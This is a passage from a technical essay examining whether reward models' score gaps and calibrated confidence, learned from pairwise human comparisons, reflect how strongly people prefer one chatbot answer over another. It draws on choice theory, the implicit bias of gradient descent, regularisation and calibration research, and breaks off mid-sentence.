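Davidson and Marschak knew that their definition fails for pairs of options where a person always makes the same choice. Nearly everyone always prefers six cents to five cents, and $5,000 to nothing. Both frequencies are 100%, so the definition treats the two preferences as equally strong, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". Their theory therefore excludes such pairs. They suggest amending the definition to include them, but warn that the mathematics might not be trivial, and don't attempt it.

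Excluding frequencies of exactly 100% doesn't help much in practice, because people make slips. A rater who always sees which answer is better, but answers at random 2% of the time through inattention, will pick the better answer 99% of the time, since half of the random answers are right by luck. This frequency is the same whether the worse answer contains a spelling mistake or recommends a lethal dose, so it measures the rater's attention rather than the size of the improvement.

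How obvious an improvement is depends partly on how similar the two options are. Suppose a person choosing between a formal and a chatty answer picks each half the time. If a copy of the formal answer contains a spelling mistake, the mistake is easy to see next to the original, and the person picks the original 99% of the time. But the mistake hardly matters to someone choosing between formal and chatty wording, so the person might pick the chatty answer over the misspelled formal one only 51% of the time.

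No utility scale fits these three frequencies. The quadruple condition implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a person picks a over b and b over c at least half the time each, they must pick a over c at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Here the person picks the chatty answer over the clean formal one 50% of the time, and the clean formal answer over the misspelled one 99% of the time. They should therefore pick the chatty answer over the misspelled one at least 99% of the time, but they do so only 51% of the time.

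*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) handles such cases by making the choice frequency depend on the utility gap divided by a distance between the options, which is small when the options are alike. Suppose the frequency of choosing the better answer is a logistic function of this ratio, and the misspelled formal answer has 0.046 less utility than either the correctly spelled one or the chatty one. If the distance between the two formal answers is 0.01, the ratio is 4.6 and the frequency is 99%. If the distance between the chatty answer and the misspelled one is 1, the ratio is 0.046 and the frequency is 51%. He and Natenzon call the ratio the strength of preference, but if strength means a difference in utility, it is only the numerator.

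Dominance can have the same effect. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Ryan (2020), in *Reconciling Dominance and Stochastic Transitivity in Random Binary Choice*, considers pairs of gambles that have the same best and worst prizes, but one gives a higher chance of the best prize. A person can see which gamble is better without judging how valuable the prizes are. Correcting one spelling mistake in an otherwise identical answer creates a similar comparison.

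A large difference in value can also go with a choice frequency near half. Two medical answers may recommend different doses of a drug in equally confident prose, when one of the doses is dangerous. A rater without medical training can't tell which is safe and may pick each half the time, while a pharmacist would choose the safe dose almost every time. The difference in value to the patient is the same in both cases, but a reward built from the lay rater's choices would score the two answers equally, even though correcting the dose might save a life.

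### What noisy choices leave open

These counterexamples concern the size of a utility gap, but without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies don't even show which of two options has the higher utility. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) describes this as an identification problem, because different combinations of utilities and errors can produce exactly the same choices.

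A choice records only which option seemed better at that moment, not by how much. Suppose a person picks A over B 60% of the time. When they pick A, it seems better by 1, and when they pick B, it seems better by 2. The average difference is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so B has the higher utility even though the person usually picks A. If B instead seems better by only 1 when they pick it, the average is +0.2 and A has the higher utility. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell these cases apart, because the frequency is 60% in both. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove more generally that if the errors in how much better an option seems can have any distribution with an average of zero, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. They don't present this as a discovery, since specialists already knew it.

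Stronger assumptions about the errors let us infer more from choice frequency. If errors are symmetric, meaning that an error in favour of A is as likely as an equally large error in favour of B, then the option chosen more than half the time has the higher utility. If errors also have the same distribution in every comparison, a higher frequency means a larger utility gap. If that distribution is known to be logistic or normal, the frequency gives the size of the gap in units of the typical error. Choices that violate the quadruple condition refute the assumption of a common distribution, but no pattern of choices can prove it, because nobody observes the errors directly. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show that response times can sometimes replace these assumptions, since people tend to decide faster when the gap is large.

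A common distribution of errors is a strong assumption for reward models, because it requires a rater to be as error-prone when comparing two computer programs as when comparing two poems. If comparing programs is twice as noisy, then choosing one program over another 75% of the time reflects twice as large a gap in value as choosing one poem over another 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would assign both pairs the same score gap, and so undervalue improvements to programs by half.

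### Disagreement between people

The frequencies so far have described one person's repeated choices, but preference datasets usually pool choices from many people, most of whom judge a given pair at most once. If 60% of them choose A, each person might be wavering between A and B, or 60% might always choose A and 40% always choose B, with no one wavering. The Bradley-Terry gap is 0.41 either way. In the second case it measures disagreement, and everyone may feel strongly. Asking each person the same question several times would distinguish the two cases.

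An example from Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer shows that when choices are pooled across people, the option chosen more often can have the lower average utility. People choose between a certain payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. A person values a payment of x at x^α, where α is uniformly distributed across people from 0.4 to 1.4. The 60% of people with α below 1 dislike the risk and take the certain payment. Yet the gamble's average utility is higher by about 0.05, because the keenest gamblers prefer it by 2.31, while the most cautious people prefer the certain payment by only 0.83.

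The average depends on how different people's utilities are put on a common scale. In the example, everyone's utility for a payment of 1 is set at 1. If everyone's utility for a payment of 20 is set at 1 instead, the certain payment has the higher average, again by about 0.05. Rescaling a person's utilities does not change their preferences, so everyone's choices between these options stay the same. A developer who wants a reward to represent a group's average strength of preference must therefore decide how to compare utilities across people, which choice frequencies cannot determine.

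Standard reward modelling makes this judgment implicitly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the voting rule behind the example from Zhao and colleagues. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often. An answer's Borda count is then its winning frequency added up over all the alternatives. Fitting the model adjusts the scores until, for every answer i,

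Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j P(i, j)

where j runs over all the answers, and an answer counts as beating itself half the time. The right-hand side is the Borda count, plus that constant half. The left-hand side is the same function of r_i for every answer, and it rises with r_i. So an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

An example shows how this differs from majority choice. Suppose 60% of users rank a blunt answer first, a tactful one second and an evasive one last. The other 40% rank the tactful answer first, the evasive one second and the blunt one last. The blunt answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a Borda count of 1.2. The tactful answer beats the blunt one 40% of the time and always beats the evasive one, for a count of 1.4. The evasive answer has a count of 0.4. With the evasive answer's score set at 0, the fitted scores are 1.55 for the tactful answer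 and 1.24 for the blunt one.

| Comparison | Actual frequency | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt over tactful | 60% | 42% |
| Blunt over evasive | 60% | 78% |
| Tactful over evasive | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that most users prefer the tactful answer to the blunt one, but most prefer the blunt one. It gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can reproduce all three choice frequencies. The ranking also depends on whether the evasive answer is included. Without the evasive answer, the blunt answer would score 0.41 higher than the tactful one.

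The data also cannot show whether the tactful answer should win, because the rankings, frequencies and fitted scores would be identical in two different situations. If the 40% who prefer tact find bluntness deeply hurtful, and the 60% who prefer bluntness do so only mildly, the tactful answer is a sensible compromise. If the 60% find tact a serious obstacle to understanding, and the 40% barely mind bluntness, the blunt answer is better overall.

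### Experiments on the link

Whether one person's choices become more consistent as the utility gap grows is partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from choices between gambles. Davidson and Marschak ran an early test with 17 students from a logic class at Stanford. Each made 319 choices between bets on small sums, and dice marked with nonsense syllables decided the outcomes. The researchers had hoped to measure choice frequencies by repeating pairs, but students in a pilot study almost always repeated their first choice, apparently because they remembered it. The researchers therefore never offered a student the same pair twice in the main experiment.

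Instead, they looked for cycles, in which a student picks a over b, b over c and c over a. Each student judged 76 sets of three bets. Random choice would produce 19 cycles on average, and strong transitivity would produce about 10.5, assuming that all the frequencies it permits are equally likely. The students averaged 10.4. A parallel test, which used bets to compare one gap in utility with another, gave an average of 10.7. These results are good evidence against random choice, but weak evidence that frequency tracks strength. A student with a fixed ranking and no variation would produce no cycles, so a low count doesn't show that the variation depends on the size of the gap.

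Later experiments tested the Fechnerian assumption more directly, and several rejected it. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, describes a 1998 test by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. Suppose two gambles both include the same chance of winning a bicycle. Replacing the bicycle with a watch in both gambles changes their expected utilities by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. If choice frequency depends only on this gap, it should stay the same too. Loomes and Sugden's data strongly contradict this prediction. Ryan points out that expected utility could be wrong instead of the assumption about errors, because the prediction depends on both.

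The basic Fechnerian model assumes that the noise in a person's valuation of a gamble is independent of other features of the decision. *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012) reports systematic violations of this assumption. In *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models* (Pan, 2022), people chose repeatedly between pairs of prospects. The results refute the hypothesis that the probability of choosing a prospect increases with how strongly the person prefers it, but they are consistent with scalability, a weaker relationship between utility and choice.

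In a scalable model, the frequency of choosing a over b rises with the utility of a and falls with the utility of b, but it need not depend on the difference alone. Ryan gives an example in which utilities run from 0 to 1 and, when a is at least as good as b,

P(a, b) = ½ + ½ u(a)² (u(a) − u(b))

Take four options with utilities of 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0. The person picks the first over the second 56.25% of the time, and the third over the fourth equally often, although the second utility gap is four times as large (1/2 versus 1/8). Assigning different utilities cannot make choice frequency track the size of the gap, because the frequencies violate the quadruple condition. Since the two frequencies are equal, the condition requires the person to pick the first option over the third at least as often as the second over the fourth, but the formula gives 75% and 83.5%. If human preferences are like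 this, a reward model can predict every choice frequency exactly and still misstate how large the improvements are.

Even if consistency doesn't depend exactly on the utility gap, there is good evidence that people are usually more consistent when the gap is larger. In perception experiments, people make fewer mistakes about which of two lights is brighter or two sounds is louder as the difference grows. For preferences, researchers first have to estimate the utilities, and a standard model fitted to a set of choices will tend to show this relationship in those same choices because the model assumes it.

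Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2021), in *Choice consistency and strength of preference*, addressed this problem by estimating people's utilities from some of their choices between lotteries and examining consistency in the rest. People chose more consistently when the estimated utilities of the two lotteries were further apart. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, used the same approach with 103 participants in Zurich. They estimated each participant's utilities from single choices in 20 pairs of lotteries and examined consistency across four choices in each of 37 other pairs, with the repetitions spread through the session in random order. Choices varied most when the two lotteries had similar estimated utilities.

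This result bears on a rival explanation, that people vary their choices on purpose. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva argued for it in 2017, saying that differences in expected utility did little to explain which choices varied. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues reanalysed the 2017 experiment and found that the pairs labelled "hard" differed in expected value by at most $7.25, while those labelled "easy" differed by $15 to $60. The labels were therefore nearly a measure of the utility gap, so including them in the statistical analysis hid the gap's own effect.

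People do sometimes randomise on purpose. Adamo and Coricelli tracked computer mouse movements and found that people's paths to their chosen option became much more direct after the first of several immediate repetitions, but not when the repetitions were spread out. They interpret this as evidence of deliberate randomising. But even deliberate randomising may be related to strength. In their second experiment, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues let participants leave a decision to a coin toss. They halved all the prizes in some pairs of lotteries, which shrank the gaps between the lotteries, and participants chose the coin toss more often for those pairs.

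These experiments are the best support for the second premise, though they cover a narrow range of choices. All the options were lotteries in the same format with money prizes, so a large difference between two options was usually easy to see. Two pairs of chatbot answers can be equally easy to compare even when the choice matters much more in one pair, as with the medical and spelling corrections. Even among lotteries, frequency is limited in how well it can distinguish strong preferences from one another. In the Zurich experiment, participants made the same choice all four times in 81% of cases. Someone who picks an option 90% of the time would pick it all four times in about two-thirds of cases, so four identical choices are weak evidence of whether a preference is moderate or overwhelming.

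## What a classifier learns when each comparison is seen once

The Zurich experiment could measure consistency because it asked each question four times. Preference datasets for chatbots rarely repeat a question. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast them with Chatbot Arena, where people had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. With that much data, an analyst can count how often one chatbot beats another. In an ordinary preference dataset, each pair is judged once, so the winner's observed frequency is always 100%.

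When a classifier sees a pair compared only once, its confidence about that pair comes partly from the training procedure and partly from what it has learned from other pairs. It can't come from counting how often each option was preferred.

### One pair with one label

Suppose a person picks A over B once, and the reward model can set the score gap m for this pair without affecting any other pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is

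loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

This is 0.69 when the gap is 0, 0.049 when it is 3 and 0.0067 when it is 5. A larger gap always lowers the loss a little further, so no finite gap is best. Training keeps widening the gap, but more and more slowly, because the slope of the loss flattens out. With very small training steps, the gap grows at the rate

dm/dt = 1 / (1 + e^m)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by their size. Starting from a gap of 0, the solution satisfies m + e^m = t + 1. Once t is large, e^m makes up nearly all of the left-hand side, so m is roughly ln t. At t = 100 the gap is 4.57 and the confidence is 0.99. At t = 10,000 the gap is 9.21 and the confidence is 0.9999. The evidence is one choice by one person in both cases.

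The reward model's extra training also affects the policy. Under the KL-penalized objective, policy training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(m/β). With β = 1, that factor is 97 for the reward model that stopped at t = 100 and about 10,000 for the one that kept training.

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made a related argument in 2023 about preferences that never vary. If A always beats B, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the weight β on the KL penalty. The same can happen when the real preference is far from unanimous, because a single label always looks unanimous. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the group's experiment on a small artificial choice problem, in which DPO was prone to this overfitting. Their alternative, IPO, could avoid it because its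 objective uses the probability itself instead of the logit, which has no upper limit.

Developers have other ways to keep the gap finite. One is to add a penalty of λm²/2 to the loss, where λ sets how costly large gaps are. The total is smallest where the slope of the penalty cancels the slope of the loss:

λm = 1 / (1 + e^m)

| Penalty λ | Score gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
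| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The same label gives a confidence anywhere from 0.60 to 0.995, depending on the developer's choice of λ. Choosing λ well would not solve the problem, because this calculation gives every pair the same gap. Suppose one person judges the medical correction, the spelling correction and the choice between formal and chatty wording, once each. With λ = 0.01, all three pairs get a gap of 3.36, although people divide 99 to 1 on the first two and 55 to 45 on the third. The gap for the wording pair also has a 45% chance of favouring the less popular answer.

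### Many pairs and a separating boundary

A real reward model computes all its scores from shared weights, so the pairs are not independent. The single-pair result still holds for a whole dataset if the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights scores every chosen answer above the rejected one. Separability is common when a model has many more adjustable weights than training examples. A large network can often fit every label, including the mistaken ones.

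Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to a linear classifier in this situation. Its weights after training time t are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) grows much more slowly than ln t, and for almost all datasets stays within a fixed bound. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution. For comparisons, it is the smallest set of weights that gives every chosen answer a lead of at least 1. Training approaches it because a pair with a large gap has a tiny effect on the weights, roughly in proportion to e^(−m). Late in training, the pairs with the smallest gaps therefore determine almost all of the remaining changes. The theorem covers a reward model directly if its last layer is the only part still in training, since the score is then a weighted sum of fixed features.

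A small example shows how this affects the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose the medical correction changes a single feature by 1, and the spelling correction changes a different single feature by 3 because the network happens to respond more strongly to spelling. People have labelled each pair once, and both weights start at 0.

| Training recipe | Medical gap | Spelling gap | Ratio of spelling to medical |
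|---|---|---|---|
| One step of size 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Trained to the optimum with a penalty on squared weights, λ = 0.1 | 1.63 | 3.28 | 2.0 |
| No penalty, t = 10,000 | 9.21 | 11.41 | 1.2 |

With more training, the ratio approaches 1, because the maximum-margin solution gives both pairs a gap of exactly 1. Neither ratio, 9 or 1, depends on how valuable the corrections are. The gap mostly depends on how much the features differ between the two answers early in training, and later on how many separate features favour the chosen answer. An answer that fixed both mistakes would eventually get twice the gap of one that fixed only one.

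Inflating every score gap by the same factor does little harm, because a developer can correct for it by adjusting β. Doubling every gap has exactly the same effect on the policy as halving β, and developers usually choose β by trial and error anyway. But adjusting β can't correct the ratio between two gaps, which in the example ranges from 9 to nearly 1 depending on when training stops. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes a similar distinction between the scale of the weights, which grows forever, and their direction, which converges.

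The choice of algorithm can also change the ratios. Soudry and colleagues used Adam, a standard method for training neural networks that adapts its step sizes, to train a classifier on a simple dataset. The classifier labeled every training example correctly but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction that ordinary gradient descent approaches.

Their experiment with a deep network shows the problem with judging a classifier only by its accuracy. They trained the network to sort small photographs into ten categories and tracked its performance on photographs not used in training.

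| | After 50 passes through the data | After 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Error on training images | 4% | 0% |
| Error on held-out images | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Cross-entropy loss on held-out images | 0.52 | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes, but its probabilities became worse forecasts because it was now extremely confident about the images it still got wrong. Soudry and colleagues recommend using held-out error instead of held-out loss to decide when to stop training. That is good advice for someone who only needs labels, but a developer who follows it when training a reward model will tend to get a better ranking with more exaggerated gaps between scores. The theorem applies to deep networks only in special cases, so the experiment provides better evidence than the proof does that large models behave this way.

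### A classifier in a maze

Robotics researchers have met this problem with success classifiers. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied tasks in which the user supplies only examples of successful final states. VICE, an earlier method they wanted to improve, trains a classifier to distinguish those examples from states the robot has visited, and uses the logarithm of the classifier's confidence as the reward. As the robot visits new states, VICE adds them to the negative examples and retrains the classifier.

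One of their tests was a two-dimensional maze. The agent started in the top left corner, the success examples were in the bottom right, and a zigzag corridor connected them. A classifier trained to convergence drew a sharp boundary around the goal and gave almost no graded signal elsewhere. This was correct in a sense, because a state halfway along the corridor is not a success, but an agent there receives practically the same reward whichever way it moves and so has nothing to learn from. Regularisation and early stopping made the reward smoother, but it no longer identified the goal accurately. VICE also tended to reward straight-line closeness to the goal, which left the agent stuck behind a wall.

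*MURAL* gets a graded reward from the classifier's uncertainty instead. For each state, it asks what would happen if that state joined the training data, first as a success and then as a failure. If p₁ is the probability of success that the classifier would report in the first case, and p₀ the probability of failure in the second, then the reward is

p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

A state that closely resembles known failures gets a low reward, because the classifier can't easily fit it as a success. The classifier can fit either label to a state unlike anything in the data, so that state gets a reward near 0.5. If the classifier treats each state separately, the reward is (G + 1)/(N + G + 2), where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state and G is the number of times it appears among the success examples. An unvisited state with no success examples gets 0.5, and after eight visits it gets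 0.1. Retraining the classifier twice for every state would have taken more than four hours per round of training in the maze. An approximation by Li and colleagues took 39 seconds.

With this reward, agents learned the maze and six other navigation and robotics tasks, and generally did better than agents trained with VICE. To find where the useful signal came from, the researchers divided the maze into 256 cells and scrambled their coordinates, so that cells with similar coordinates were no longer close together. *MURAL* still solved the maze in most runs because it rewarded the agent for exploring, while VICE did much worse. *MURAL* worked better in the original maze, where similar coordinates usually meant a similar position. This suggests that the graded part of the reward reflected novelty and resemblance to the goal, which can help an agent find its way but don't measure how valuable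 a state is.

### Similar pairs as a substitute for repetition

A reward model can't set every gap separately, and this is the best reason to think that it learns something about strength after all. Suppose ten prompts each have a formal and a chatty answer, and one person judges each pair once. The formal answer wins six times and the chatty answer wins four times. If the pairs look almost identical to the model, it has to give them all nearly the same gap m in favour of formality. The total loss is then

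6 ln(1 + e^(−m)) + 4 ln(1 + e^m)

which is smallest at m = ln(6/4), or 0.41, where the confidence is 60%. Nobody judged any pair twice, but the model has recovered the frequency by treating similar pairs as repetitions of one question.

Kaufmann and colleagues make this argument in an appendix to *ResponseRank*, whose method learns strength from additional signals such as response times. If people choose more consistently when the difference in utility is larger, then choice frequencies reflect strength, and cross-entropy training rewards a model for predicting those frequencies accurately. The model must also give each answer a single score, which limits the possible combinations of gaps between scores, and a smooth network gives similar answers similar scores. Kaufmann and colleagues add that if the learned gaps were arbitrary, policies trained on them would be unlikely to work as well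 as they do. This last point is weaker, since a reward model that ranks answers correctly but badly distorts the gaps could still improve a chatbot a great deal.

Developers often train reward models on each comparison only once, which also helps. Soudry and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of early stopping. Each label is new to the model when it arrives, so the upward and downward corrections to the model's prediction cancel only when that prediction matches the true choice frequency. Memorising individual labels becomes a serious problem mainly when the model sees them again. But one pass may end long before the corrections cancel, especially for unusual kinds of pairs.

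Kaufmann and colleagues also tested this by simulating people with a hidden utility function over items with 20 numerical attributes. They trained a small neural network on 50 comparisons between items, then measured the correlation between the sizes of the learned gaps and the true utility gaps on new items. The correlation would be 0 for a network that had learned nothing about size and 1 for a perfect one. With ordinary Bradley-Terry training, it averaged 0.53 over 100 runs. With half as many comparisons, it was about 0.35. So the network learned something about preference strength from choices alone, although at 0.53 the learned sizes account for only about 28% of the variation in the true ones.

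A likely explanation for this result is that items with very different attributes tended to have very different utilities, and the network gave such items very different scores. Training was also short, with 200 steps and a mild penalty on the weights, which kept the gaps between scores from growing indefinitely. Conflicting labels don't seem to explain the result, because the average correlation was 0.53 both when about 8% of the simulated person's choices were mistakes and when the person always chose the item with higher utility.

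The simulation had an important advantage, because the network's inputs were exactly the attributes that determined utility. For chatbot answers, a small difference in the text can make a large difference in value. Changing one digit in a drug dose may barely affect a network's features, while rewriting a friendly answer in a formal style affects many of them. A smooth model would then assign a larger gap to the change of style, unless its training data included enough dosing errors for it to learn that they matter.

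Similar pairs are also a poor substitute for repetition when preferences are lopsided. If people choose the better answer 99% of the time, a group of 100 similar pairs has a 37% chance of containing no dissenting label. When that happens, the gap can again grow without limit.

Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is smooth enough, a neural network trained on single comparisons predicts choice probabilities more accurately as the dataset grows. But the bound on the error in the score gaps computed from those probabilities grows in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the choice probability. This factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and 101 when p is 0.99, so the same small error in the probability produces an error in the gap about 25 times as large at 0.99 as at 0.5. They recommend collecting comparisons between answers of fairly similar quality, which give the most reliable gaps but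 leave out the large improvements whose size a developer may most want to know.

The model also needs to compare gaps in one subject with gaps in another. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if people only compare poems with poems and programs with programs, the data do not show how a poem's score relates to a program's. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats this as a general property of comparison data. It proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the pattern of choices in the data, whether or not people's choices follow such a model. How efficiently training does so depends on the margins between answers and on how well the comparisons connect the answers.

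Even perfect smoothing recovers only the frequency of a preference, not its strength, so the medical and spelling corrections still get the same gap. The implicit-learning argument can therefore support the first premise, that confidence matches frequency, but the second, that frequency matches strength, remains an assumption.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by asking for less. Their paper is the published version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, and it formalises the claim that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. A learned reward r̂ is order-consistent with the true reward r if, for any two answers,

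(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0

Whenever A is truly better than B, the learned reward also scores A higher, though the gap between their scores can be any size. With separable data, the gaps can grow without limit, but this is harmless here because a correct ranking stays correct as the scores become more extreme.

Correct order is enough to pick the best of several finished answers and to label the better answer in each pair for later training with DPO. Sun and colleagues also list contextual bandits, in which a system sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward. If the reward of every action is certain, learned scores in the right order still identify the best action.

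An order-consistent reward model ranks answers correctly, but that is not enough when the policy divides its probability among several answers. Suppose three answers to a prompt have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the starting model gives them equal probability. With β = 1, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. An order-consistent reward model might score the same answers 0, 1 and 8, and the policy would then choose the top answer 99.9% of the time. The sizes of the rewards also matter for trade-offs between prompts and when the developer adds a helpfulness score to a safety score.

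Instead of using the Bradley-Terry model, Sun and colleagues split up the pairs, label every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, and train an ordinary classifier on individual answers. They use the classifier's logit as the reward. This logit reflects how likely an answer is to be preferred over the answers it is typically compared with, so an adequate answer that happened to be compared with weak ones could get a higher reward than a good answer compared with strong ones.

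The researchers compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 experiments, using six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model labeled the comparisons and judged the final answers. For each prompt, each new reward model picked the answer it rated best out of 500. The classifiers generally picked better answers, and their results worsened less as the share of wrong labels rose. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

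Choosing the best of 500 answers tests only the order of the scores, mainly near the top. The experiments are good evidence that an ordinary classifier can rank answers, but they don't show that the gaps between its scores would work in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues did not test this because training a separate policy for each of their thousands of set-ups would have been too expensive. They also simulated the labels on the assumption that mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward between two answers grows. Real raters may not behave this way when a serious error is hard to notice.

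They also compared ordinary labelling, in which both answers respond to the same prompt, with labelling that pairs answers to different prompts. The second method produced better reward models, especially when two answers to the same prompt tended to be of similar quality. It would also connect the scores of otherwise unconnected subjects, such as poems and programs. A reward model can label these pairs easily because it gives every answer a number, but a person may find it strange to decide whether a good poem is better than a mediocre program.

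### Limits on the score gap

Other researchers want to keep the gaps but prevent extreme ones. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied how extreme scores arise inside the network. A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of numbers, the hidden state, by a fixed set of weights to get the score. Hidden states with greater geometric length allow larger scores. They found that Bradley-Terry training spreads these lengths out excessively, and they identify this spread as the main reason that reward models fit their training data well but do worse on new prompts and on answers from unfamiliar models.

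Their remedy is to add a penalty whenever the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. The reward models they trained this way were more accurate on every combination of old and new prompts and models they tested. With high-quality data and 8-billion-parameter models, the method beat the best earlier reward models of that size by more than 5% on difficult comparisons. A chatbot trained with one of these reward models wrote answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chatbot answers.

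Those improvements are useful, but they concern accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, not whether the gaps match strength of preference. The penalty also doesn't directly limit the gap within a pair, since scores of +50 and −50 sum to zero and would incur no penalty. The reduction in extreme scores is therefore an empirical result from trained networks that the formula alone does not guarantee.

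Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, do prove a limit. Their reward model does not report only a single probability that A beats B. It reports a whole distribution over what that probability might be, with an average μ and a second number that says how concentrated the distribution is. Training rewards the model for making the recorded choice likely, but penalises it for moving away from a uniform distribution, in which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best average for a pair with one label is

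μ = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

With a penalty of λ = 1, the classifier's confidence is 2/3, which corresponds to a log-odds gap of 0.69. With λ = 0.1, it is 11/12, a gap of 2.4. The confidence can't reach 1 while the penalty is above zero, however long training lasts.

If k people have chosen A, nobody has chosen B, and nothing else is known about how often people prefer A, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next person chooses A as (k + 1)/(k + 2). The Bayesian reward model follows this rule with k = 1/λ, and *MURAL*'s formula for separate states has the same form. Each label is one vote, so setting λ to 1 counts it correctly, while setting λ to 0.1 counts it as ten. With λ = 1, the model gives a reasonable estimate for a pair about which nothing else is known, but it gives the same 2/3 to the medical correction, the spelling correction and the choice of wording.

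The model can do better than this when it has other evidence. Its developers include up to 16 example comparisons in the prompt to show the model whose preferences to predict, and they reduce λ in proportion to the number of examples. With more examples, the model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8%. In a test on moral dilemmas, the developers reversed some of the choices in the examples and checked whether the model's preferences shifted by a matching amount. The model's preferences matched the change more accurately than those of a language model acting as a judge. Unlike a single label, these examples show a mixture of choices for and against, and the model's confidence can follow the proportions of that mixture.

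## What calibrated confidence tells us

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches the frequency of the label it predicts. Writing p for the confidence and y = 1 for the cases where the label occurs, the condition is

P(y = 1 | confidence = p) = p, for every p

This is the first premise of the argument from confidence to strength, and it is the easiest of the four to test and repair.

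The condition applies only to gaps between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that converting a single answer's Bradley-Terry score into the probability that the answer is correct requires a separate calibration step.

### Measuring calibration

A test set rarely contains many comparisons with exactly the same confidence, so analysts sort them into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between confidence and frequency across the bins:

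ECE = Σ_k (n_k/n) × |f_k − p_k|

For each bin k, n_k is the number of comparisons, f_k is the observed frequency and p_k is the average confidence. The total number of comparisons is n. The table shows results for an invented reward model tested on 1,000 comparisons.

| Average confidence in the favoured answer | Comparisons | People chose the favoured answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 400 | 220 (55%) | 0 |
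| 0.75 | 300 | 210 (70%) | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 255 (85%) | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.045, or 4.5%. The model is overconfident, most of all where its confidence is highest.

Preference datasets usually list the chosen answer first, so an analyst who bins pairs by the predicted probability that the first answer wins will find that it won 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. The table instead avoids it by recording the confidence in whichever answer the model rates as more likely to win.

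A low ECE can hide large errors in the score gaps, and it is least informative about near-unanimous choices. If a model's confidence is 0.999 where the true frequency is 0.99, the error in probability is only 0.009, but the score gap is 6.9 when it should be 4.6.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) illustrates this with weather forecasts. A forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, but it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, so the forecasts are right on average but wrong for both kinds. Similarly, a reward model could report 0.8 for comparisons of poems and of programs when people agree with it on 70% of the poems and 90% of the programs. With equal numbers of each, its ECE would be zero. The correct score gaps would be 0.85 for poems and 2.2 for programs, but the model would give 1.4 for both.

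### Proper scoring rules

*Know What You Don't Know*, a 2025 paper on process reward models, identifies a more basic weakness of ECE, which is that a classifier gets an ECE of zero if it always reports the average frequency in the dataset. For pairs counted in both orders, that average is 50%. A reward model that gives every answer the same score is therefore perfectly calibrated, but a policy could learn nothing from it.

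Analysts can avoid this problem by scoring each prediction separately with a proper scoring rule, one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose a label occurs with probability q and the forecaster reports p. The logarithmic score is the same as the cross-entropy loss, and its expected value is

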